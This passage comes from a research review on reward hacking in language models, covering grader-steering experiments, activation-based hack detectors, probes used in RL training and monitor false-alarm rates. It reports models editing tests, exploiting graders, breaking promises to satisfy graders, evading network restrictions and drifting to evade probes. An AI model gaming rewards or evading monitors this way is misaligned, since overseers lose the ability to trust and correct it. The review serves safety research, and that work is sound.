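An experiment from September 2026 came closer to this, although it changed the kind of grader and not whether the model expected one. The researchers wrote 270 pairs of prompts for Qwen3.6-27B. One prompt in each pair said that a script would check the answer, and the other said that a person would evaluate it. They averaged the differences in activation at the end of the prompts to get a steering vector, then added it at layer 36 while the model worked on other tasks.

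Steering toward the automated grader made the model more willing to cause a death or leak information in simulated workplaces. In a text-based adventure game, it sought more power and did more physical harm, though it deceived and manipulated less. On 100 software tasks where the project's history accidentally contained the solutions, the model looked them up in 6 attempts when steered toward the human grader and in 15 when steered toward the automated one.

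Surprisingly, the grader's identity affects all of this. No ordinary grading script would reward killing someone, so the model can't simply be doing what it thinks the script will reward. The researchers' best guess is that training has given the model ruthless habits that appear in contexts resembling automatically graded tasks, without the model thinking about graders at all. They noted that Qwen seldom wrote about a grader.

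The geometry of the vectors fits this guess. The researchers computed two more directions, one from no statement about grading to a human grader and one from no statement to an automated grader. The two were similar in length, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Much of what they share may represent the presence of a grader, or just an extra sentence about the task. The original steering vector is the difference between them. When two vectors have the same length, their difference is at right angles to their sum, so the steering vector contains almost nothing of what the two directions share. The experiment therefore mostly tests the distinction between automated and human graders, and provides little evidence about grader awareness in general.

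The prompts also changed both the grader and the criterion, because the script checked whether the answer was correct while the person rated how good it was. One reader separated the two in a quick follow-up with 48 tasks. The table shows how steering changed the gap between a response's score under a stated grading rule and its general quality. A larger gap means more gaming of the rule.

| Steering vector | Gap when steered away from automated grading | Gap when steered toward it |
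|---|---|---|
| Original vector | 5 | 32 |
| Script versus person only | 8 | 30 |
| Correctness versus quality only | 11 | 16 |
| Random | 17 | 14 |

The grader's identity accounts for most of the effect on gaming. A representation of exploiting the grader does not seem to, since the original vector's similarity to a direction for exploiting versus cooperating was 0.005. Its similarity to a direction for machines versus people, made from sentences that don't mention evaluation, was 0.54. This supports the objection that a direction made from sentences about graders may represent a more ordinary distinction, such as machines versus people.

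The results for the random vector are a reason for caution about the more dramatic effects. At this strength, the rate of leaking information was 94 percent when steering in one direction along the random vector and 48 percent in the other, nearly as large a difference as the original vector produced. The effect on gaming is much better supported than the effect on leaking.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

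Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, measure reward-seeking without steering the model. They test how much its behavior changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Their main comparison uses harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is more correct.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would be simpler, but a capable model may treat such a statement as a test. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose what users wanted because it thought graders would reward this choice. They therefore used invented documents to train a belief about the grader's preference into the weights. The documents never show an AI system acting on this information, so the model can't imitate one.

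In early trials with documents about only one party, models drew conclusions about the others. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The final method sets two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants double quotation marks and the leadership wants single ones, and another copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in log-odds between the copies:

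Δ = logit(rate of double quotes when the grader wants them) − logit(rate when the leadership wants them)

A positive Δ means the model sides with the grader. In the promise-breaking experiment with OpenAI's o3, Δ was about 0.7 at the early checkpoint and about 4.2 at the late one.

To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please the grader, the users and the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for two of the versions, but the one trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favored the grader.

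They then applied the method to four checkpoints of o3, making 36 fine-tuned copies of each. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favor of the grader grew during RL, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or European law. Gaps between pairs of parties that did not include the grader changed much less, which suggests that later checkpoints were not simply better at acting on whatever the documents taught them.

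Training that rewarded hacking had a larger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to edit their unit tests. The average shift toward the grader's preferred way of building lists rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than a single exploit.

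The evidence on o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short tasks. Fine-tuning might also change more than the intended belief, and Højmark and colleagues did not broadly compare the original and fine-tuned models. Still, the method has an advantage over a probe or an NLA, because the researchers know what they tried to teach the model and don't need to infer its beliefs from its activations.

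If the model believes the documents, it should doubt its reward. It has learned that the grader rewards different things from those the developer wants, so a high score from that grader is evidence that the model did what the developer did not want. In one example, the late o3 checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards a broken promise as a failure. It then predicted that the unit tests would fail if it kept its promise, and broke the promise. As with Qwen on contradictory tests, recognizing the conflict did not lead to better behavior.

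Nobody seems to have looked for this recognition in the activations of such models, although the method would suit it well. Researchers could train a model on documents saying that the grader and the leadership disagree about quotation marks but agree about loops, then record its activations on tasks involving either topic. They could repeat this with a second model and the topics swapped. A probe for the presence of a grader should give the same result for both topics, but a probe for doubt about the reward should give a higher reading for whichever topic the documents describe as disputed.

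## Using such a signal to monitor a model

Training a large model produces far more episodes than people can read, so developers need to choose which ones to examine. A reward-hack detector picks out episodes that resemble known hacks, while a monitor of doubt would pick out those in which the model's activations indicate that the score is probably wrong. Nobody seems to have built such a monitor, but the table shows how an ideal version would differ from a hack detector.

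| What happens | Detector of known hacks | Monitor of doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes by using a familiar exploit | Alarm | Alarm |
| The model passes by using an exploit unlike any in the detector's examples | Perhaps no alarm | Alarm |
| A faulty test rejects a program that the model has good reason to think is correct | No alarm | Alarm |
| The model breaks a rule but solves the task | Probably an alarm | No alarm |
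| The model and the tests both miss a bug | No alarm | No alarm |

A monitor of doubt would add the most in cases like the rejected program, where the grader is at fault and the model has done nothing suspicious. Such cases occur in training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model sometimes reinterpreted problems it judged to contain typos, without flagging the discrepancy. A hack detector isn't designed to flag an honest attempt at a reinterpreted problem, but a monitor of doubt might flag it, and an engineer could then fix the typo.

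Building a hack detector by subtraction can remove information about faulty tests. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) recorded Qwen3.5-27B working on ImpossibleBench tasks. They computed one direction from passages where the model was hacking and another from passages where it declined to hack, then subtracted the second from the first. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, and the researchers suspect that the shared part reflects the approaching end of the task. It could also contain the recognition that a test is wrong, since a model usually has to notice this before it either exploits the test or refuses to. The subtraction removes the shared part, so the result may separate hacks from refusals well but still be useless for finding faulty tests.

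### Detectors that work while the model writes

The existing activation-based detectors all look for reward hacking. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) built one from SAE features in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then trained SAEs on the last four layers and a linear classifier for each layer to tell which version had produced an activation. The monitor averages the classifiers' outputs over all tokens and layers and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

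The researchers tested the signal on new versions trained on mixtures with 5 to 90 percent hacking examples, and compared its alarms with GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of hacks caught, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 on versions trained partly or wholly on hacks. In Llama the signal was highest early in the reasoning, while in Qwen it rose towards the end.

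The labels are a weakness because they record which version of the model wrote the text, not whether the text contains a hack. A classifier could succeed by recognizing any lasting effect of the fine-tuning, such as a change in style. The F1 scores also can't show whether the monitor finds hacks that a reader would miss, because the monitor is scored against another model's reading of the answer.

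In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labeled individual programs instead. They collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve a programming problem. It could edit the tests in some runs but only read them in others. The prompts permitted shortcuts; under a neutral prompt, only 0.9 percent of 4,000 runs contained one. GPT-5.4 judged whether the final files showed a shortcut, such as a rewritten test or a hard-coded answer.

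HACKTRACE's main activation-based detector reads two layers while the model writes, scores every token and averages the eight highest scores. The researchers calculated the AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so that a detector couldn't raise its AUROC by identifying which problems are easy to cheat on. This detector's average was 0.987. Combining several such readouts with 22 simple features of the final files raised the figure to 0.997 and took about 8 milliseconds. The combination caught 99 percent of shortcuts at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest runs.

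The dataset also records whether each shortcut worked, meaning that the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden set. This label comes much closer to marking a wrong reward. In 150 runs the model took a shortcut but the program also passed the hidden tests, so the reward was correct. Detectors trained only on successful exploits were poor at detecting attempts, with AUROCs of 0.13 to 0.65 on problems with editable tests. Jiang and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure for a monitor of behavior. However, a monitor of doubt about the reward should behave somewhat like this, because a failed exploit correctly receives zero reward.

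The two activation-based detectors trained on successful exploits scored 0.968 and 0.987 at finding them, while a classifier that used only the file features scored 0.833. The activations came from before the last round of tests, so the detectors had to predict an undeserved pass without that round's results. This is probably the best result so far on detecting a wrong reward from activations. However, it is based on only 333 successful exploits on 20 problems, and three of the problems account for 80 percent of them, leaving about four for each of the other 17.

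### Scanning transcripts from training

Anthropic used SAE features to search Mythos Preview's training for behavior that nobody had labeled in advance. The procedure had five steps:

1. An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts and used them to find features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress.
2. The researchers regularly sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript.
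3. They flagged a transcript if that maximum was in the top 1 percent compared with a reference set.
4. A Claude model grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers dropped groups where the feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading a text about deception.
5. People reviewed the most worrying groups.

A threshold at the top 1 percent still produces many alarms. With 20 unrelated features, about 18 percent of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold (1 − 0.99²⁰), so a large part of the work is discarding false alarms.

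In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for anything related to scoring. The model eventually found files with the grading criteria. In another episode, features for snooping and for bypassing security were active while the model used a desktop application finder to run commands that its tools didn't offer.

A third episode is closer to the purpose of a doubt monitor. The model had to make a code change that involved deleting files, but an unintended bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. While it considered this, a feature for guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing was active. The solution was valid, so the reward was probably correct, and the feature suggests that the model represented its action, rather than its score, as wrong. Even so, the feature's activation pointed to an environment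 that didn't work as its designers intended. A signal that tends to occur in faulty environments can help find them, even if it doesn't represent doubt about the reward.

Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that the scan had found. It reports these as case studies and gives no detection rate, so they show that such a scan can find real problems but not how many it misses.

### When reading the output is enough

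The main objection to monitoring such a signal is that a hack usually leaves traces in the output, where a simple check can find them. In a small 2026 experiment, for example, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to evaluate arithmetic expressions, using a checker that also accepted the value you get by treating every minus sign as a plus. The model never found this hack by itself. The researcher then lengthened the expressions, printed the wrong value in the prompt as a "previous attempt" and included an example that copied it. Within about five training steps, the model was copying the value every time.

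A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But checking whether the answer matched the number in the prompt classified every answer correctly, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. Before the model started writing, when a warning would have been most useful, the probe was close to chance at 0.565. When the researcher tried to produce a better-disguised hack by requiring at least four lines of working, the model learned to do the arithmetic instead.

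HACKTRACE's results partly support the objection. The file features alone detected shortcuts with an AUROC of 0.985, almost the same as the main activation-based detector's. They did slightly better than that detector where the model could edit the tests (0.991 against 0.981) and worse where it couldn't (0.973 against 0.997).

The objection holds when the hack is visible in the text and someone knows what to look for. In the arithmetic experiment, the researcher had planted the bug, so writing a check for it was easy. If developers had such a check for a real grader, they could add it to the grader. They need a monitor for the faults that remain, and nobody knows which features to compute for those.

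Reading activations can also help detect hacking earlier, because they are available before the output is complete. Three quarters of the way through the final turn, HACKTRACE's main activation-based detector already had an AUROC of 0.949. Beigi and colleagues' probes also detected knowledge of exploits well before sustained hacking began.

The more interesting exception is an output that looks right when only the model has evidence that it is wrong. Suppose a model writes a biography that includes a plausible date. A grader without a source can't tell whether the model remembered the date or made it up, but the model's activations may differ between the two cases. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) left open whether some states that matter for safety can be detected only from a model's internals.

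Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have since constructed such a case in *Telling FIBS*. They used copies of Qwen3.6-27B trained to pursue different hidden goals and to deny having them. Two copies each denied having a particular goal, and only one of them was lying. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same form, so no reader could have told which copy was lying. A probe separated the transcripts with an AUROC of 0.995. The researchers had trained the probe mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, and not on denials of hidden goals.

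Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested eight such models separately, comparing each one's denials of its own goal with its denials of goals it didn't have. The AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997, with a median of 0.908. They argue that the lowest-scoring model may not have believed it had the goal, and note that a probe can be no more accurate than the model's belief. A simpler method did about as well as the probe. They asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies, which gave a median of 0.913.

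Similarly, when a model submits a proof containing a step it couldn't justify, the grader reads the same text as if the model had checked the step. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on graded work, in which two models submit the same wrong answer but only one has evidence that the answer is wrong. That test would show whether a monitor of doubt can detect something that a reader of the output would miss.

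### How many alarms would be real

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. In the earlier example, 1 percent of 10,000 runs were affected, and the detector flagged 90 percent of those and 5 percent of the rest. Only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15 percent, were real.

Real problems in training may be much rarer than this. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 summarize several hundred thousand of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. In about 0.2 percent of episodes, Mythos Preview expanded its access within its environment after being blocked, and in about 0.05 percent it tried to get around network restrictions. The table shows what share of alarms would be real at these rates, for the monitor above and for one with HACKTRACE's reported accuracy.

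| Share of episodes affected | 90% detection, 5% false alarms | 99% detection, 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 50% |
| 0.2% | 3.5% | 17% |
| 0.05% | 0.9% | 4.7% |

The 5 percent figure is realistic for an activation-based monitor. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) tested one on 553 programs, about half of them hacks. It flagged every hack and 14 of the 275 programs labeled honest. In that test, 95 percent of the alarms were real, but if only 1 percent of programs were hacks, about 17 percent of the alarms would be real.

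Some of those 14 alarms may have been correct, because responses were labeled only by their final answers. A judge model found passages related to hacking in the reasoning of ten of the responses, including one where the monitored model settled on an exploit but stopped before writing any code. If those ten count as correct alarms, the false alarm rate falls to about 1.5 percent, and at a 1 percent hack rate about 40 percent of alarms would be correct.

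A monitor with many false alarms can still save reviewers work. In the example with 585 alarms, they read 6 percent of the transcripts and see 90 of the 100 real cases. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a similar arrangement in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 percent to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide.

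Suppose a second reviewer confirms 90 percent of the real alarms and 5 percent of the false ones, independently of the monitor. That leaves 81 real alarms and about 25 false ones, so 77 percent of the confirmed alarms are real. But a reviewer who reads only the transcript would probably dismiss the alarms for which a monitor of doubt is most useful, where the output looks right and the only evidence against it is inside the model. Confirming those alarms requires evidence from outside the transcript.

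### Averaging over one environment

Other episodes with the same grader can provide further evidence. A broken grader tends to be wrong repeatedly, while false alarms may be spread over all environments. Wrong rewards can be concentrated in a few problems. In HACKTRACE's data, three of 190 problems accounted for most of the successful exploits where the tests were editable.

Suppose there are 100 environments with 400 episodes each. Ten environments have a broken grader that gives a wrong reward in 10 percent of episodes, and the other 90 have sound graders. Overall, 1 percent of episodes are affected, as before. With 90 percent detection and 5 percent false alarms, the expected number of alarms is

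- sound grader: 400 × 0.05 = 20
- broken grader: 400 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 54

If errors are independent, the number of alarms in a sound environment has a standard deviation of about 4.4. Fewer than one in a thousand sound environments would produce more than 35 alarms, compared with more than 99 percent of broken ones. A monitor that used this threshold could therefore flag almost all the broken graders and hardly any sound ones, even though 85 percent of its individual alarms are false.

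False alarms are unlikely to be independent, though. Tasks in one environment share their wording, tools and style. If an environment teaches computer security, features for bypassing security may be active in every episode, however reliable the grader is. With a correlation of ρ between the false alarms of any two episodes in the same environment, the variance of the alarm rate over n episodes is

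p(1 − p) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

where p is the average false alarm rate. Correlation makes the 400 episodes worth fewer independent ones. The last column compares the 8.5-point difference between the alarm rates of broken and sound environments with the standard deviation among sound ones.

| Correlation ρ | Equivalent number of independent episodes | Standard deviation of the alarm rate | Difference in standard deviations |
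|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 1.1 points | 7.8 |
| 0.01 | 80 | 2.4 points | 3.5 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 5.0 points | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 9.8 points | 0.9 |

A correlation ρ of only 0.05 removes most of the benefit, and more data won't restore it, because any number of episodes is equivalent to at most 1/ρ = 20 independent ones.

Developers can reduce the problem by measuring a separate baseline for each environment. They could run the same tasks with a grader they know to be sound, or hand-check a few dozen episodes to estimate that environment's false alarm rate. Comparing the signal with that of an earlier checkpoint may also help if the grader has changed since then.

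The usual accuracy figures don't reveal this issue. HACKTRACE's headline AUROC compares runs on the same problem, which removes the differences between problems that averaging by environment depends on. An AUROC that pools all the problems is more informative here. On editable tests, the main activation-based detector did as well pooled (0.984) as within problems (0.981), while a classifier based on word frequencies fell from 0.946 within problems to 0.878 pooled.

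Missed cases can also be correlated. If an answer key contains a common misconception that the model shares, the signal will indicate no doubt about the reward in any of the affected episodes, so averaging across them will not reveal the error.

### What to check before trusting a monitor

A monitor meant to find unknown faults has to work on graders unlike those used to build it. HACKTRACE's detectors scored 0.99 on types of cheating within the solution that were absent from their training data, but only 0.76 to 0.82 on test tampering when they were trained without it. In a different coding environment, one readout scored 0.917, while the readout that had looked best on the original data scored 0.634. All of these graders are software tests. A monitor of doubt would also have to work with reward models and human raters, and it should be tested on graders that reject correct work.

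A probe usually has to be retrained for each new model, because another model's activations may use different directions. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found a way to train one before the model starts to hack. A separate language model wrote examples of exploiting a test, considering an exploit but rejecting it, and solving the problem honestly. They ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever hacked, trained a monitor on the resulting activations, and froze the monitor. After 360 steps of RL, the model hacked often, and the frozen monitor located the hacking tokens in its output with an AUROC of 0.995. The same texts could be used to prepare a monitor for any model. But the researchers tested only one update to the model, which changed the weights through a small set of added parameters, and their examples showed the kind of exploit they expected.

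**Long outputs.** HACKTRACE's model wrote at most 600 tokens per turn, while the runs that Meek and colleagues studied were about 80,000 tokens long. Averaging over that many tokens dilutes a brief signal. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99 percent of those in very long ones. Using the highest-scoring tokens instead can cause too many false alarms, and one such probe flagged 82 percent of harmless long prompts. If each token had a 1 in 100,000 chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others, a 600-token answer would set off at least one 0.6 percent of the time and an 80,000-token run 55 percent of the time. A probe that averaged over windows of ten tokens and took the highest average missed 3 percent of the attacks in long prompts and flagged about 1 percent of the harmless ones.

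**Drift during training.** A monitor can lose accuracy as the model changes or finds new ways to hack. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write biographies with a reward that favored detail, and the model learned to invent facts. Their probe caught 68 percent of the hacks in the data it was trained on, but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during RL. In their coding environment, four language models used as monitors judged programs about equally well before RL, but lost different amounts of accuracy during it. The monitors' scores affected the reward in these runs, so the policy could gain reward by evading them. A monitor whose scores don't affect the reward might lose less accuracy.

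Developers could measure drift by deliberately breaking the graders in some environments, making some accept wrong answers and others reject correct ones. At regular intervals, they would run the current model in these environments and in matching ones with sound graders, without updating its weights, so that it can't learn to exploit the planted faults. If the monitor's alarm rate in the broken environments falls towards its rate in the sound ones, the monitor is getting worse at detecting those faults. Some of the faults should be of kinds that developers didn't use to build the monitor, since those best test whether it can find unknown faults.

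## Using such a signal in training

If a monitor only flags episodes for review, the optimizer still reinforces whatever the faulty grader rewarded. A developer who trusted the monitor could also use its signal to change the training. "Reinforcing the model's doubt" could mean at least four things, and they would teach a model quite different behavior.

### Four ways to reinforce doubt

Let r be the proxy reward, either 0 or 1, and let d be the doubt, from 0 to 1, that a probe reads from the activations.

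- **Penalize doubt.** The reward becomes r − d.
- **Discount the reward.** The reward becomes r(1 − d).
- **Reward reports of doubt.** The answer still earns r, and a separate reward depends on how accurately the model reports problems with its answer or score.
- **Reward the activation.** The reward becomes r + d.

The table applies these rules to the four kinds of program from the earlier comparison, assuming a perfect probe.

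| Program | Intended reward | Proxy reward | Penalize | Discount | Reward the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the tests pass it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An exploit, and the tests pass it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Correct, but a faulty test rejects it | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, and the tests reject it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Penalizing the model's doubt about its reward removes the gain from exploits, but it also gives a correct program that a faulty test rejects a lower reward than a wrong program. When a test is faulty, an exploit would receive 0 and the correct program −1. The model would learn to avoid any answer whose score it expects to be wrong, including honest work.

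Discounting values a pass only as far as it is evidence of good work. It does nothing for the correct program that the grader rejected. The formula r(1 − d) + (1 − r)d would match the intended reward in all four rows, but it would let the model earn a reward based on its own opinion when the grader gave none. A model that was confidently wrong would then earn a high score for its mistake.

The discount also depends on when the probe reads the activations. In the earlier worked example, a model with 1 percent confidence in its answer should have 14 percent doubt about the verdict's accuracy before the verdict is given, and 94 percent after a pass. In ordinary training the model's input never includes the verdict, so even a perfect probe would cut the reward for that pass only to 0.86, when it should be 0.06. The training program has the verdict, so it would do better to read the model's confidence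 in its answer and combine the two.

Rewarding a model for reporting an exploit leaves the reward for the exploit itself at 1. Used alone, this would teach the model to hack and then report the hack, which helps only if someone acts on the report.

Rewarding the activation gives the exploit the highest reward. A model could increase its reward by seeking out faulty graders, or by raising the activation on every answer until it carried no information. Nobody seems to have rewarded a doubt activation in training, and the results in the table suggest that doing so would be a mistake.

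All three rules that put d into the answer's reward share a weakness that a table assuming a perfect probe can't show. Training can raise the total reward by changing either the model's behavior or the internal representations the probe reads.

### What happened when a probe set the penalty

Wong and colleagues measured both kinds of change. They trained Qwen3-4B, without written reasoning, in three environments with known loopholes, and ran each experiment with ten random seeds. In the coding environment, the model earned 0.5 for code that compiled and 3 more for passing tests that it could overwrite. In the medical environment, it earned 1 for agreeing with a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. The biography environment rewarded detail, as described earlier.

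The basic intervention subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever a monitor flagged a response. One monitor was a probe trained on data from other tasks, and another was a larger language model that read the output. In the coding environment, most runs with this penalty still ended in hacking. Models trained against the probe finished slightly worse at honest coding than they started, while those trained against the language model finished slightly better but still far below models trained without the loophole.

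The researchers separated two reasons for the probe's failure. The model may favor hacks that the probe never recognized, in which case the probe also misses them in the original model's activations. Alternatively, training may change the model's activations. To measure this change, they ran the same text through the trained and original models and defined representation drift as the trained model's probe score minus the original model's. Scores run from 0 to 1, so a drift of −0.24 means that the probe's score on identical text fell by about a quarter of the scale.

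| Probe | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on other tasks | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Trained on hacks from this environment, used on new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Trained on hacks from this environment, used on the same seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The model first hacked in ways the probe missed, and its activations drifted only after hacking had become common. This drift is somewhat surprising because the optimizer never computed how to change the activations to lower the probe's score. Giving smaller penalties to low-scoring responses was enough to cause it.

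The middle row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to train on doubt. The probe built from this environment's own hacks suppressed hacking on new seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training data, but it also drifted the most. A developer who looked only at the hack rate would have thought the probe was working well. Building a new probe for each exact run avoids drift, but requires first doing that run without protection.

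A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict whether it would work. Wong and colleagues also built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Those with 70 or 90 percent accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that were equally or more accurate, because the model could not learn to exploit random errors.

Their explanation for the 90 percent monitor comes down to expected reward. With a penalty of 3, the figures they give correspond to

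- hacking: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8
- an honest attempt with a 35 percent chance of success: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The model solved about 20 percent of these problems before training. At that rate, an honest attempt would also be worth 0.8, so the penalty would give the model no reason to prefer it. A monitor's success therefore depends partly on how hard the tasks are. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60 percent of runs on an easier set.

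Stronger penalties reduced hacking but increased drift. Penalties worth half the correctness reward did not reduce hacking. With a penalty worth twice that reward and proportional to the monitor's score, 40 percent of runs ended up giving almost only wrong answers. Screening, which drops flagged responses from training, caused no drift when probes did the flagging, but hacks that the probe missed still spread.

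With better settings, monitors worked well in some environments. In the medical environment, with easier problems, a lower alarm threshold and screening, the probe cut the rate of agreeing with wrong guesses by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the improved probe cut hacking by only 9 points, while an improved language model monitor cut it by 86. No method removed hacking completely without reducing performance, and all these results come from one small model.

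### Cutting the reward for answers that look like shortcuts

Wu and Tang report a better result in a similar coding environment. Their method, Advantage Modification, is the closest existing test of discounting. It projects each response's activations onto their "shortcut" direction, compares the result with the other responses to the same problem, and cuts the reward of those above the group's average. In the more successful version, the new reward is

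r′ = r · (1 − α · σ(z)) if z > 0, and r′ = r otherwise

where z is the number of standard deviations above the group average, σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1, and α sets the strength.

| After training | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | Phi-4-mini: honest accuracy | Llama-3.2-3B: hack rate | Llama-3.2-3B: honest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
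| Removing the direction while the model writes | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Penalty from a language model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Ordinary training without the loophole gave accuracies of 15.2 and 6.8 percent, so the method recovered most of the lost ability. Two Qwen3 models showed a similar drop in hacking.

However, these figures come from α = 2, which is too strong to act as a discount. A response barely above average loses its whole reward, and for one a standard deviation above average, a reward of 3.5 becomes −1.6. With α = 1, the formula does discount the reward, but Phi-4-mini still hacked 84 percent of the time. This may be because a hack one standard deviation above average would keep a reward of 0.94, more than the 0.5 for an honest program that compiles but fails. Wu and Tang's results are therefore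 much stronger evidence for penalizing shortcuts than for discounting rewards in proportion to doubt.

Because the penalty compares responses only within a group, if all the responses to a problem are hacks, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward, and training favors the hacks that the direction detects least. Wu and Tang did not check that the direction stays stable under the penalty. They also describe taking the reading at the end of the prompt. Every response in a group would have the same activations there, and so the same score, so the method can only work if the reading is taken from the response.

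The direction may represent a plan to exploit a metric, so it isn't a measure of doubt either. A model that wrote a correct program and suspected that the test was faulty would probably not activate the direction, which is good here because training would not penalize the model for honest suspicion.

### Probes as the reward itself

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, obtained the most favorable result on training with probes. In *Features as Rewards*, its researchers tried to reduce false claims in Gemma-3-12B-IT's long factual answers. They used a model with web search to label claims and attempted corrections as true or false, then trained probes to predict those labels from Gemma's activations. While training Gemma, they used one set of probes to locate doubtful claims, had Gemma propose corrections or retractions, and used other probes' scores for those proposals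 as the reward.

The complete system produced 58 percent fewer false claims, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Most of the improvement came from inserting corrections while the model wrote, which kept later sentences from building on an error. Changes in what the trained model wrote on its own accounted for about 10 of the 58 points. Monitoring and correcting the original model, without any training, reduced false claims by about 31 percent.

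The probes read activations from a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. Changes in the trained model's activations therefore could not affect the reward. After about 360 training steps, the probes worked just as well on the trained model's activations, so there was little sign of the drift that Wong and colleagues found.

Yeung and Ramaswamy got the opposite result when they replaced an exact checker for arithmetic puzzles with their highly accurate correctness probe. The probe read a reference copy of the model, which they updated to the latest checkpoint each round. For about 30 steps, the probe's score stayed close to the true accuracy. By step 99, the average probe score had risen to 0.99, while accuracy had fallen from 57 to 32 percent. A second run, which started from the model before RL, failed almost immediately.

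Before this training, correct solutions tended to use a certain style of explanation, and the probe had learned the style along with correctness. By the end of the second run, every response used that style, whether or not the answer was right. Reading from a separate copy doesn't help, because the text itself changes.

Yeung and Ramaswamy also report that steering along the probe's direction had no effect on accuracy before training but did have one afterwards. At one steering strength, accuracy was 8 points higher than with a random direction, but less than 2 points higher than with no steering, because steering along the random direction had lowered accuracy. There were also only 97 test cases, so this is weak evidence that the direction had become part of how the model works.

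Three gentler uses of the probe look safer:

- **Multiplying it by the checker's score.** A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, whatever the probe's score. Accuracy was 61.1 percent, compared with 58.3 percent for ordinary training, a difference that could be chance.
- **Selecting responses.** Training on the four responses out of eight that the probe scored highest, with the checker still setting the reward, gave 59.8 percent. The model also learned to give about half as many answers per response.
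- **Using it as a baseline.** The training program subtracts the average probe score of the other responses in the group from each response's reward. This can make updates less noisy, but doesn't change which responses earn more on average. Yeung and Ramaswamy argue that this is safe by construction, and did not test it.

Multiplication was safe here because the checker was exact. Its success therefore doesn't show that discounting a faulty grader's reward by doubt would be safe, even though the operation is the same. When a faulty grader accepts an exploit, the first factor is 1, so only the probe can reduce the exploit's reward.

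### Why some of these attempts worked

| Experiment | Role of the probe | Did another reward favor the bad behavior? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, coding | Penalty | Yes | Most runs still hacked |
| Wu and Tang, coding | Penalty within each group | Yes | Hacking fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent |
| Goodfire, factual claims | Whole reward | No | 58 percent fewer false claims, mostly from inserted corrections |
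| Yeung and Ramaswamy, arithmetic | Whole reward | No | Accuracy fell by 25 points |
| Yeung and Ramaswamy, arithmetic | Multiplier on an exact check | No | No collapse |

Goodfire attributes its success partly to reading a frozen copy of the model. That probably prevented drift, but the arithmetic experiment shows that text can satisfy a probe without being right. A more important difference may be how easily the model could earn the reward honestly. A model that can't remember a date can always retract it, but one with half a billion parameters often can't solve the puzzle and can much more easily imitate the style of a solution. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that easier problems reduce hacking.

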